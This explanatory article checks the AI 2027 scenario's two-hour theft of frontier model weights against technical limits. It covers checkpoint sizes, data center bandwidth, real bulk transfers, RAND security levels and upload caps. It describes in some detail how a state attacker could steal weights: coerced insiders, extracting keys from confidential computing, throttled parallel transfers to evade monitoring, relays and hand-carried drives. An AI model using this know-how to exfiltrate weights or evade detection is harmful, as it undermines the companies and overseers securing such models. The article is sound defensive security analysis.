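# Could a frontier AI model's weights be stolen within hours? The theft scene in AI 2027 tested against technical limits

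## The theft scene in AI 2027 and what it assumes

Model weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained AI model out of the systems of the company that built it. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a leading model may have trillions of them. Engineers save the weights at a given moment as a checkpoint, which is an ordinary but enormous computer file. Anyone with that file and suitable software can run the model. In security, exfiltration means the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected system, and egress means any data leaving a data center, permitted or not.

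The file is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US policy research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who has the weights can skip the computing, data collection and research that went into training. The thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into. The RAND researchers considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know. Once a copy is stolen, the company can't filter what people ask of it or switch it off.

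The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025, though it listed other break-ins at leading companies. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak is much of a precedent for a foreign intelligence service stealing a guarded file from an American data center, so assessing that possibility requires reasoning from scenarios and from the engineering.

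### A scenario with numbers in it

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland a highly ranked forecaster. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI safety and policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and announced prizes for the best alternative scenarios. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also warned that their forecast was better grounded through 2026 than after it, and the theft takes place in February 2027.

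The theft scene in *AI 2027* specifies a file size, a duration, a transfer rate and a method of access. This makes it unusually easy to check, since other scenarios in which a state steals a model seldom give a file size or a duration.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, an AI that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research and is kept for internal use. Chinese intelligence has been working to steal OpenBrain's weights since mid-2026. Its officers think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten security, so the leadership decides to wait for a better model instead of stealing the older Agent-1 at once.

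### The operation

By February, Chinese intelligence has had a foothold inside OpenBrain for years, which it has used to collect research secrets and occasionally code. These are smaller and easier to carry off than model weights. According to a footnote in the version of *AI 2027* posted on the forum LessWrong, the spies are often coerced, for instance through family in China.

The theft itself begins with an insider, a person with legitimate access who helps the thief willingly, under coercion or unknowingly. This insider has administrator credentials for servers that run copies of Agent-2 on Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, chips built to run AI models. The servers use confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even an administrator should not be able to read it. The attackers bypass this protection by attacking the hardware and obtaining the encryption keys.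 Then they start a routine update of the model, or wait for one, and copy the checkpoint.

In *AI 2027*, the attackers steal the weights in pieces from about 25 servers. Each piece is about 4% of a checkpoint of roughly 3 terabytes (TB), which the scenario rounds to 100 gigabytes (GB) per server. *AI 2027* assumes that the whole data center can send out about 100 GB per second, and the attackers keep each server under about 1 GB per second to avoid a conspicuous spike. At that speed, each piece takes a couple of minutes to leave the data center. The attackers fool or disable the live monitoring, pass the pieces through a series of relays to China, and decrypt them there with the stolen keys. The operation takes under two hours from the first compromised server to the last piece.

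Early one morning, a traffic monitor, itself a copy of Agent-1, flags an anomalous transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. This seems to conflict with a passage a few paragraphs later, where AI 2027 says the monitoring was deceived or disabled. The two passages are consistent if the alarm came too late to matter. AI 2027 suggests this reading when it calls the theft a "smash and grab", which it explains as fast but non-covert. The scene therefore requires only that the transfer finish before anyone blocks it, even if someone detects it.

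The LessWrong copy has a different and apparently older wording of the scene. In that version, the file is about 2.5 TB, each piece takes under five minutes, and the insider's credentials alone give control of the protected environment. The current text also requires an attack on the hardware, yet both versions put the total at under two hours. The estimate is probably a rough judgment rather than a sum of timed stages, since adding a difficult step did not change it.

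### Six claims to test

Taken apart, the scene comes down to six claims that evidence could support or refute.

1. **Size.** The checkpoint of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is about 3 TB. (The scenario and its supplements differ on this figure.)
2. **Rate.** The data center can send about 100 GB per second to the outside world, and 25 servers can use up to a quarter of that. No egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data may leave per second or per day, gets in the way.
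3. **Invisibility.** The transfer escapes notice, or at least nobody blocks it before it ends. The quantity to measure is the stopping time, which runs from the start of a transfer until someone notices and blocks it.
4. **Access.** One insider's administrator credentials, together with keys from protected memory, are enough to reach the weights on about 25 servers. Two-party authorization, a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, is either absent or easy to get around.
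5. **Total time.** Everything between the first compromised server and the last fragment fits into two hours.
6. **Usability.** The stolen file is of use to its new owner. DeepCent has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own mix of chips, and in the story it does so within a month or so.

The scene depends much more on some of these assumptions than on others. A 10 TB checkpoint would make the theft take longer but wouldn't prevent it. If an administrator's credentials gave no access to the weights, the transfer couldn't happen. A strict egress cap wouldn't stop the break-in, but it would stretch the transfer from hours to months. OpenBrain uses such a cap to protect the next model, Agent-3, after Agent-2 is stolen.

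### What the two hours leave out

AI 2027 applies its two-hour figure only to what it calls the active part of the operation. At 1 GB per second, sending 100 GB takes 100 seconds. If all 25 servers send at once, the checkpoint is copied in about two minutes. If they take turns, sending 3 TB takes 50 minutes. Either way, more than half of the two hours remains for taking over servers, extracting keys and catching an update.

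OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so attackers who wait for the next update could remain on compromised servers for most of a day, with the risk of detection growing every hour. A two-hour theft is believable only if they can trigger the update themselves or know in advance when it will come.

The theft also relies on years of infiltration, and the plan to take the weights is itself more than half a year old by February 2027. In *Security Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on security, Dean (2025) estimates that by December 2026, 2,000 OpenBrain employees have privileged access to research secrets and 20 of them are leaking to China. That 1% rate is up from a starting assumption of 0.5%, which Dean thought roughly in line with the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. But people who know research secrets don't necessarily administer servers,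 so the estimate makes a well-placed insider plausible but doesn't show that there is one.

The two-hour theft in *AI 2027* comes after years of preparation and before weeks or months of engineering. DeepCent must decrypt the pieces, assemble them and get the model working on hardware that is on average worse and less uniform than OpenBrain's. By August 2027, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained Agent-2, but its research still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of computing power.

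### How well defended OpenBrain is

How surprising the theft is depends on which attackers OpenBrain built its defenses to resist. The usual measure is a scale that RAND developed after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It pairs five security levels (SL1 to SL5) with five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). A system at a given level should be able to stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones. The budgets and team sizes below come from Dean's summary.

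| Level | Attackers it should stop | What such an operation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
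| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

RAND also listed the minimum measures a company would need for each level. Those for SL3 include giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, using software interfaces that make copying difficult, and detecting anomalies automatically. SL4 adds confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. SL5 calls for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use. In 2024 the researchers judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels and much less about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others held that no system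 could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Dean adapted the scale to model weights. A company is at a given weights security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing frontier weights in under two months. OpenBrain is at level 2 at the end of 2025, at level 3 at the end of 2026, and still at level 3 in April 2027, two months after the theft. (Dean put the real OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and thought Google might be at level 3.) Level 3 defenses are meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, and they carry no assurance against a state. The success of Chinese intelligence therefore follows almost from the definitions, and a reader who accepts OpenBrain's rating should not find the theft itself far-fetched.

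The rating is much less informative about speed. Two months is about 720 times as long as two hours, so a theft that took seven weeks would expose the same weakness as the one in the story. Dean also allows more time for detection, expecting the US government to learn of the theft within a month, whereas in the story an alarm goes off during the transfer.

The scene is in tension with the supplement on outbound bandwidth. Dean described the main challenge of level 3 as restricting the high-bandwidth internet connections that leave a data center, and expected companies to have reason to do it in 2026. But in the scene, a company already at level 3 has about 100 GB per second of egress and seriously restricts its connections only after the theft. A company that had reached level 3 in Dean's sense would probably not have left that much capacity within the thieves' reach. RAND's benchmarks fit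 the open connections better, since hardware limits on output first appear there at SL4, but they make the lone insider harder to explain, because approval by more than one person is already an SL3 measure. The scene therefore requires OpenBrain to have uneven defenses, with the weights encrypted in memory, which is an SL4 measure, but accessible through a single administrator's credentials.

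## How large a frontier model's weights are

The checkpoint in *AI 2027* is about 3 TB, and two numbers are enough to work out what sort of model that implies. One is the number of parameters, which is another word for the individual weights. The other is the precision, meaning how many bits the file uses to store each parameter. A byte is eight bits, so:

**file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

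A parameter takes up two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits (a format called FP8), and half a byte at 4 bits. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, so the size of an 8-bit model in terabytes equals its parameter count in trillions.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 3 trillion | 6 TB | 3 TB | 1.5 TB |

A 3 TB file could therefore hold three trillion parameters at 8 bits each, half as many at 16 bits, or twice as many at 4 bits. AI 2027 doesn't specify the precision in this scene. Lower precision rounds each weight more coarsely, which can make a model slightly worse. Companies often accept that because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

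Checkpoints saved during training are usually larger than the weights alone, because they also include several extra values per parameter that let engineers resume the run after a crash. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need those values. The attackers in the scene copy from servers that run Agent-2, so the relevant size is that of the weights alone.

### Mixture-of-experts models

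Two of the largest open-weight models of 2026 (models whose weights anyone can download) are Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3.8, from Alibaba. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts. The router picks 16 for each token, and two more process every token. Each token uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or under 4%.

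This design greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model, but it doesn't make the file any smaller. The router selects experts for every token in every layer based on the text, so a page of ordinary writing can use a large share of them. Someone who copied only the parameters used to produce one word would be missing most of the parameters needed for the next.

A thief has to take all of the model's parameters, and the company that runs it has to hold all of them in its servers' memory, even though only some are active at a time. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reports that Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. At 8 bits each, the active ones would fit in about 0.1 TB. But the 8-bit version needs 2,325 gibibytes of memory (about 2.5 TB), according to vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM.

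### Published file sizes

Kimi K3 was the world's largest open-weights model when it appeared in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison gave its size on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as 1.56 TB in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Qwen3.8 has fewer parameters but a larger file because its developers released it at 16 bits per parameter, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 at 4. The Hugging Face user dudeman2512 listed an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8 at 2,453 GB, half the size of the original, in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025), Willison measured Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 at 958.52 GB and thought it might be the largest open-weight model up to then.

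| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Actual file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 0.96 TB |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026), 8-bit copy | 2.4 trillion | 8 | 2.4 TB | 2.45 TB |
| Qwen3.8, original | 2.4 trillion | 16 | 4.8 TB | about 4.9 TB |

The formula predicts the size of three of the four files to within a few percent. Kimi K3 is about 11% larger than predicted, probably because 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the weights and engineers tend to keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The Kimi K2 figure is slightly low, perhaps because Willison's tool counted in binary units, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones.

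The same model can come in files of very different sizes. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8. By the formula, it should take up at least 1.2 TB, a quarter of the original. A 4-bit file is not necessarily a degraded copy. Moonshot AI meant people to run Kimi K3 from the 1.56 TB file, and it simulated the low precision during the later stages of training so that the model learned to work with coarsely rounded weights.

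At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 TB, close to the 3 TB in the scene. So 3 TB is a realistic size for a large model of late 2026. It is harder to tell whether it is realistic for the best model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models.

Benchmark scores give some indirect evidence of how large closed models are. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, its Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5% without tools, close to GPT-5.6 Sol (44.5%) but well behind Claude Fable 5 (53.3%). Kimi K3 has under three trillion parameters, so a model of that size can evidently come near the closed frontier of mid-2026. Closed models could still be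 several times larger, since a company with more computing power might well build a bigger model for a modest gain.

### The scenario against its own supplement

For closed models, the scenario's security supplement gives Dean's April 2025 estimates of the size of the leading company's weights at 8 bits: 4 TB in December 2025, 8 TB in December 2026, 10 TB in April 2027, 8 TB in August 2027 and 5 TB in December 2027. Two versions of the table exist, one listing 1 TB for December 2024 and the other 2 TB. Dean described the growth through early 2027 as roughly a continuation of past trends, slightly reduced because companies would put more of their effort into the later stages of training. These are one forecaster's estimates, and no company has confirmed them.

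A straight line between Dean's figures for December 2026 and April 2027 gives about 9 TB for February 2027, when the theft takes place. That is three times the size of the file in the scene.

Different precisions could explain part of the gap. Nine trillion parameters take 9 TB at 8 bits but 4.5 TB at 4 bits, and the attackers copy from servers running the model, where a company has the most reason to use low precision. But OpenBrain would have to store each weight in fewer than 3 bits to get down to 3 TB. *AI 2027* also puts Agent-3, the next model, on the order of 10 TB "at full precision". If that means 16 bits, Agent-3 has about five trillion parameters, half of what Dean's 10 TB at 8 bits implies for the same spring. The most likely explanation is that nobody reconciled the story with the table.

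The table's required transfer rates are also too low for the file sizes, so Dean's numbers are best read as rough magnitudes. Dean's security levels concern theft in under two months, so a thief would need to move the 8 TB file for December 2026 at 4 TB a month or faster, but the table lists 2.5 TB a month. For December 2025, a 4 TB file would need 2 TB a month, but the table lists 1 TB.

The scene's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 25 pieces of 100 GB make 2.5 TB, not 3 TB. The pieces may be left over from the older LessWrong version, which had a 2.5 TB checkpoint. Pieces of 120 GB would total 3 TB and add 20 seconds to each server's transfer.

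These sizes don't rule out the scene, but the larger ones leave less time to spare. If all 25 servers sent at once at the scene's rate, even a 10 TB file would transfer in under seven minutes. If only one server sent at a time, the transfer alone would take more than two hours for an 8 TB file. So if Dean's table is right about the size, the scene's two-hour total requires at least some of the servers to send in parallel.

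### Whether models will keep growing

File size matters far more once a company limits how much data can leave its network, because a larger file then takes proportionally longer to steal, and each extra week gives the company more time to notice. That is why Dean counted the growing size of weights as an advantage for the defender. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can protect Agent-3 quickly by closing connections, partly because the model is so large.

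Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on *AI 2027* before its release, is less confident in this protection. He sees a trend toward smaller models trained with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Such a trend would make sense because reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of attempts, and each attempt takes less computing power with a smaller model. A company with a fixed amount of computing power may therefore get better results by giving a medium-sized model a lot of this training than by giving a very large model only a little.

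Greenblatt also objects that a thief might not need the full weights. If reinforcement learning supplies most of a model's ability, a thief could capture much of the value by transferring that ability into a different model. Greenblatt is unsure whether it will, or whether the initial training on huge amounts of text will continue to contribute more, as the scenario seems to assume. In the story, China steals only Agent-2. Greenblatt guesses that China would have gone on to steal the results of reinforcement learning from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably a full set of weights as well.

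The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Dean also expected models to shrink, from 10 TB in April 2027 to 5 TB by the end of that year, as automated research found more efficient designs. But in Dean's forecast OpenBrain's security reaches its highest level over the same months, so the company depends less on file size for protection by the time the files are smaller. Greenblatt's trend would weaken that protection earlier, while OpenBrain still relies on it.

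Open-weight models give mixed evidence on whether models are growing. The largest ones clearly have, and Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 had a year earlier. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about a Hugging Face report, the largest Chinese open model of each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those seven months. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October. The model has one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), the same number as Kimi K2, which is fifteen months older.

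File sizes have grown more slowly than parameter counts. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 the file grew by only 50 to 60 percent, because Moonshot went from 8 bits per parameter to 4, which by the formula halves the file. The company had made that change by November 2025, when it released Kimi K2 Thinking, a 4-bit model with the same trillion parameters (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). Dean's table assumes 8 bits per parameter throughout, so a defender who relied on it would overestimate how much data a thief has to move.

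Public information isn't enough to predict how large closed companies will make their models, because a firm with ten times the computing power of its open rivals may choose differently. At 5 TB a month, the rate Dean lists for April 2027, a 10 TB model would take two months to steal and a 3 TB model would take 18 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could cut a covert transfer from months to days.

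## How long the transfer takes over a data center's links

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the rate at which it moves:

**time in seconds = size in bytes ÷ rate in bytes per second**

File sizes usually come in bytes and link speeds in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte. A 100-gigabit-per-second (100 Gb/s) link therefore carries at most 12.5 gigabytes per second (12.5 GB/s) and would need at least four minutes to transfer the scene's 3 TB checkpoint. At 100 gigabytes per second (100 GB/s), the same transfer would take 30 seconds.

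The table gives times for the scene's 3 TB and for 10 TB, Dean's estimate for April 2027.

| Total rate | Same rate in bits | 3 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 GB/s | 3.3 Gb/s | 2 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 GB/s | 8 Gb/s | 50 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1.4 GB/s | 11 Gb/s | 36 minutes | 2 hours |
| 25 GB/s | 200 Gb/s | 2 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 GB/s | 800 Gb/s | 30 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |

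The 25 GB/s row is the scene at its most literal, with all 25 servers sending at once. The limit that AI 2027 sets for each server is supposed to avoid a spike in traffic, but together the servers would take up a quarter of the data center's stated capacity. To stay at 1% of it, the attackers would have to hold all the servers together to 1 GB/s. (Whether either flow would stand out depends on the data center's normal traffic and on who is watching it.)

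Moving 3 TB in two hours requires an average of 0.42 GB/s, less than half of what the scene allots to a single server. But the two hours also have to cover breaking in and extracting keys. If everything other than the transfer took 90 minutes, the transfer would need about 1.7 GB/s for 3 TB, or 5.6 GB/s for 10 TB. Both are small fractions of the 100 GB/s that the scene gives as the data center's capacity, so that figure could be far too high and the theft would still fit into two hours.

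### Whether a data center can send 100 GB per second

The scene's 100 GB/s is 800 Gb/s, which is modest by industry standards. The South Korean telecom company KT sells single lines of that capacity for connecting AI data centers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. Optical equipment can also send many channels of light down the same fiber. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a plan for training one model across 23 sites in which each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, each equal to the entire outbound capacity of the scene's data center.

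The largest published capacities are for private links between a company's own data centers. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes connections of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions (a petabit is a million gigabits). In RCR Wireless' *AI drives new demands on optical networks, Ciena says* (2026), Ciena describes routes with up to hundreds of fiber pairs and a capacity of tens of petabits per second. Ciena sells equipment for such routes and benefits from high demand, but its figure is in line with Meta's.

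Those links let distant data centers work as one cluster, but data that crosses them is still inside the company's network. A thief has to get the weights out to other networks. A closer measure of that route is peering capacity, the rate at which a company can exchange traffic directly with other networks, such as internet providers. *Microsoft AI Ready WAN Infrastructure with Cisco 8000* (Fonte, Gaisin and Subramanian, 2025) puts Microsoft's at 185 terabits per second.

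| Link | Capacity | Compared with the scene's 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise internet connection, as Epoch AI assumes it | 10 Gb/s | 1/80 |
| One KT line | 800 Gb/s | the same |
| One fiber pair with 64 channels | 51 Tb/s | 64 times |
| Microsoft's peering, whole company | 185 Tb/s | about 230 times |
| Meta's links between two regions | 16,000 to 48,000 Tb/s | 20,000 to 60,000 times |

Microsoft has more than 60 cloud regions. An even split of its peering capacity would give each one about 3 Tb/s, or nearly 400 GB/s, and a region can contain several data centers. This average is crude because traffic from any region can travel over the company's backbone and leave elsewhere, but it suggests that 100 GB/s is the right order of magnitude for a large cloud data center.

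An AI company's data center might have much less bandwidth. Text takes up very little, and Ciena itself considers the effect of text-based AI on network demand limited compared with that of models that handle images, sound and video. Agent-2 is also an internal model at the time of the theft, so the buildings that run it don't have to send its output to millions of customers. But even if OpenBrain had only the 10 Gb/s connection in the table, which Epoch AI uses as an example of a link hopelessly slow for training, it could transfer 3 TB in 40 minutes and 10 TB in two hours and 13 minutes at full speed. The theft would then take up the company's entire internet connection, which somebody would presumably notice.

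The servers can send data faster still. The GB300 NVL72 in the scene is a rack of 72 accelerators divided among 18 trays. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each tray has a network card for outside traffic, rated at up to 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s. The tray's links to other accelerators are separate and faster. In NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, the outward-facing network carries both storage traffic and internet access, with up to 40 GB/s of storage bandwidth per tray.

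The attackers' 1 GB/s is about 2% of what one tray's card can handle. At 40 GB/s, a single tray could send the whole 3 TB in 75 seconds if the links beyond it could keep up. The 18 cards in one rack can handle 900 GB/s in total, nine times the scene's figure for the entire data center. So the attackers don't need 25 servers for speed, and splitting the file among them only makes sense as a way to hide the theft. But these ratings are maximums, and a company can allow far less traffic than the hardware supports. The same card can also run a firewall independently of the server it sits in.

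### Large transfers on record

Transfers often run slower than a link's rated speed, so records of actual transfers are better evidence, and research laboratories publish unusually detailed ones. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025) reports a timed transfer of a single 2.5 TB file between US government computing centers in Illinois and California. The checkpoint in the older version of the scene is the same size. The transfer used Globus, a file transfer service popular with scientists, on a network with 100 Gb/s connections.

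The file moved from California to Illinois at 31.76 Gb/s when the storage system had spread it over 16 storage units, and at 3.92 Gb/s when it was on one. The faster rate would move 2.5 TB in about ten and a half minutes. The slower rate would take 85 minutes, or an hour and 42 minutes for 3 TB. The network was the same both times, so the eightfold difference came from how the file was stored.

The paper also describes an earlier attempt to send a petabyte (1,000 TB) in a day between two centers in Illinois. The transfer took 24 hours and three minutes, at an average of 92.4 Gb/s, or about 11.6 GB/s. With checks that every file had arrived intact, the job took almost 31 hours. At the rate without checks, 3 TB would take a little over four minutes.

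That team had tuned its transfer carefully. Four American computing centers that compared results in 2020 may be more typical. All had 100 Gb/s connections, yet the average rates between them were only 6 to 13 Gb/s. Better equipment, software and settings later raised these to between 23 and 57 Gb/s. At the slowest original rate, 3 TB would take 67 minutes and 10 TB would take three hours and 42 minutes. So the quality of the connection starts to matter for a file of the size Dean expects.

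A longer transfer shows what can cause delays. In 2022, a team copied 7.3 petabytes of climate data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to laboratories in Illinois and Tennessee. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network could in principle have made a copy in two weeks. But Livermore's file system could supply only about 1.5 GB/s, which meant at least 58 days. The copying took 77 days, partly because of maintenance periods and a misconfigured file system, and averaged a little over 1 GB/s. If the thieves lost time in the same proportion, the 50-minute transfer at 1 GB/s would take about 66 minutes.

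These scientists all had advantages that a thief would lack. They used servers built for bulk transfer, often placed outside the firewall so that it wouldn't slow the data down, and administrators at both ends were helping. They could also try again when something failed. Their records show that ordinary long-distance networks can carry a frontier model in minutes. An intruder working through a company's defenses should expect lower speeds, but would need only a small fraction of the scientists' speed to finish within hours.

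A 3 TB file is small compared with the data that large technology companies routinely move internally. Google's internal copying service, Effingo, moves about 14 TB per second in total, according to a Google employee quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo*. A 3 TB checkpoint equals about a fifth of a second of that traffic. The traffic runs between Google's own data centers, so the figure shows the scale of routine copying but is little evidence of how fast data could leave the company.

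### From the data center to China

The scene's two hours end at "full weights exfiltration", which is complete once the last piece has left the data center. The two hours therefore don't have to include the transfer through the relays to China.

How long the rest of the trip takes depends on whether the relays store the data. If each relay forwards the data as it arrives without storing it, the slowest link limits the speed of every link before it, just as Livermore's file system limited the climate data transfer. A slow link into China would then slow the transfer out of OpenBrain too. If the first relay has room to store the pieces, the transfer out of OpenBrain can finish at the speed of the first link, even if later links are slower. The authorities might still find and seize a relay in the United States or an allied country before it has sent everything on.

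Distance alone adds almost no time to the transfer. Light in optical fiber takes about five microseconds per kilometer, the figure Epoch AI uses, so a 12,000-kilometer route delays each bit by 60 milliseconds. Long routes can still reduce the transfer rate, because the sender waits longer to learn that data was lost and must be resent. How much the rate drops depends on software and line quality, and the transfers between Illinois and California worked despite a milder form of this problem.

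Undersea cables have ample capacity for a flow of this size. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second, so the scene's 25 GB/s would use 0.1% of it. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, forecasts that international bandwidth in use will grow 24% a year from 2025 to 2035. Large technology companies and other content providers accounted for 75% of that bandwidth in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are now building private networks between important data centers.

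The last link, into mainland China, is harder to assess, because global totals are a poor guide to the speed one user would get on that route. An intelligence service could presumably obtain good capacity from its own country's state-owned carriers, but it could also manage with less. At 1 Gb/s, 3 TB would take six hours and 40 minutes. At 100 Mb/s, which many home connections can reach, 3 TB would take under three days and 10 TB a little over nine.

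Such delays would make little difference to an operation that takes months of preparation and weeks of engineering afterward. "Stolen within hours" plausibly describes how long the file might take to leave OpenBrain, but China could not use the model until that engineering was done.

### Carrying the data out by hand

Someone who carries a storage device out of the building avoids the network. A 3 TB checkpoint fits on one ordinary-sized drive. The servers in the scene already contain 4 TB drives, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for the same type of rack.

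A legal transfer of AI data by suitcase shows how much a few travelers can carry. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 TB of material for training a model on Nvidia chips that the engineers' employer had rented in Malaysia. According to a Slashdot summary of the article, the engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. Malaysia was still verifying the reports six days after the article appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

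The engineers were carrying their own employer's data, so this was not a theft, and nobody was guarding the drives against them. But 80 TB is enough to hold more than 25 copies of the scene's checkpoint. If the journey took 24 hours door to door, the engineers moved data at an average of 0.93 GB/s, close to the rate *AI 2027* gives for each compromised server. Limits on network traffic can't stop people from carrying drives out, so a company has to rely on physical security by controlling who can enter the server halls, who can attach or remove a drive, and what people take with them when they leave.

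## Limits on outbound traffic

The transfer times in the previous section assume that thieves can use as much of the link as they like. An egress cap prevents this by limiting how much data can leave the network in a given period. Such caps suit AI companies unusually well because model weights are far larger than the text the companies sell. A page of English takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 3 TB checkpoint is as large as a billion pages. A company can therefore set a cap that lets ordinary answers through but would make it take weeks to copy the model out.

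The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief used the entire allowance every day at an even rate, leaving none for customers.

| Cap | Average rate | 3 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day | 93 Mb/s | 3 days | 10 days |
| 100 GB a day | 9.3 Mb/s | 30 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB a day | 0.93 Mb/s | 300 days | 1,000 days |

With a cap of 100 GB a day, the scene's data center would need a full day to send what it could otherwise send in one second. Even a very loose cap would rule out the scene as written. Copying 3 TB in two hours requires an average rate equal to 36 TB a day, so a two-hour theft over the network is impossible under any cap that keeps traffic below that rate. A theft "within hours" is harder to exclude, because at 10 TB a day a 3 TB file would take only a little over seven hours. If the company capped only the daily total and not the speed, the file would fit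 within one day's allowance and could be copied out in minutes.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. In the forum post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Harvard researcher Roy Rinberg (2026) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives people time to notice and respond. A slow one takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one unimportant. Rinberg expects a cap to turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, and monitoring and response to then stop it. The theft in AI 2027 is fast, and a cap of 100 GB a day would make it intermediate.

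### The upload-limits proposal

Rinberg's work builds on Ryan Greenblatt's proposal in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt considered the basic idea already well known and focused on whether the numbers could work, which depends on how much data a model's servers have to send out over the model's working life. If the total were smaller than the weights, a company could set a lifetime limit on outbound data that would stop anyone from copying the full file over the network, even someone with complete control of the servers.

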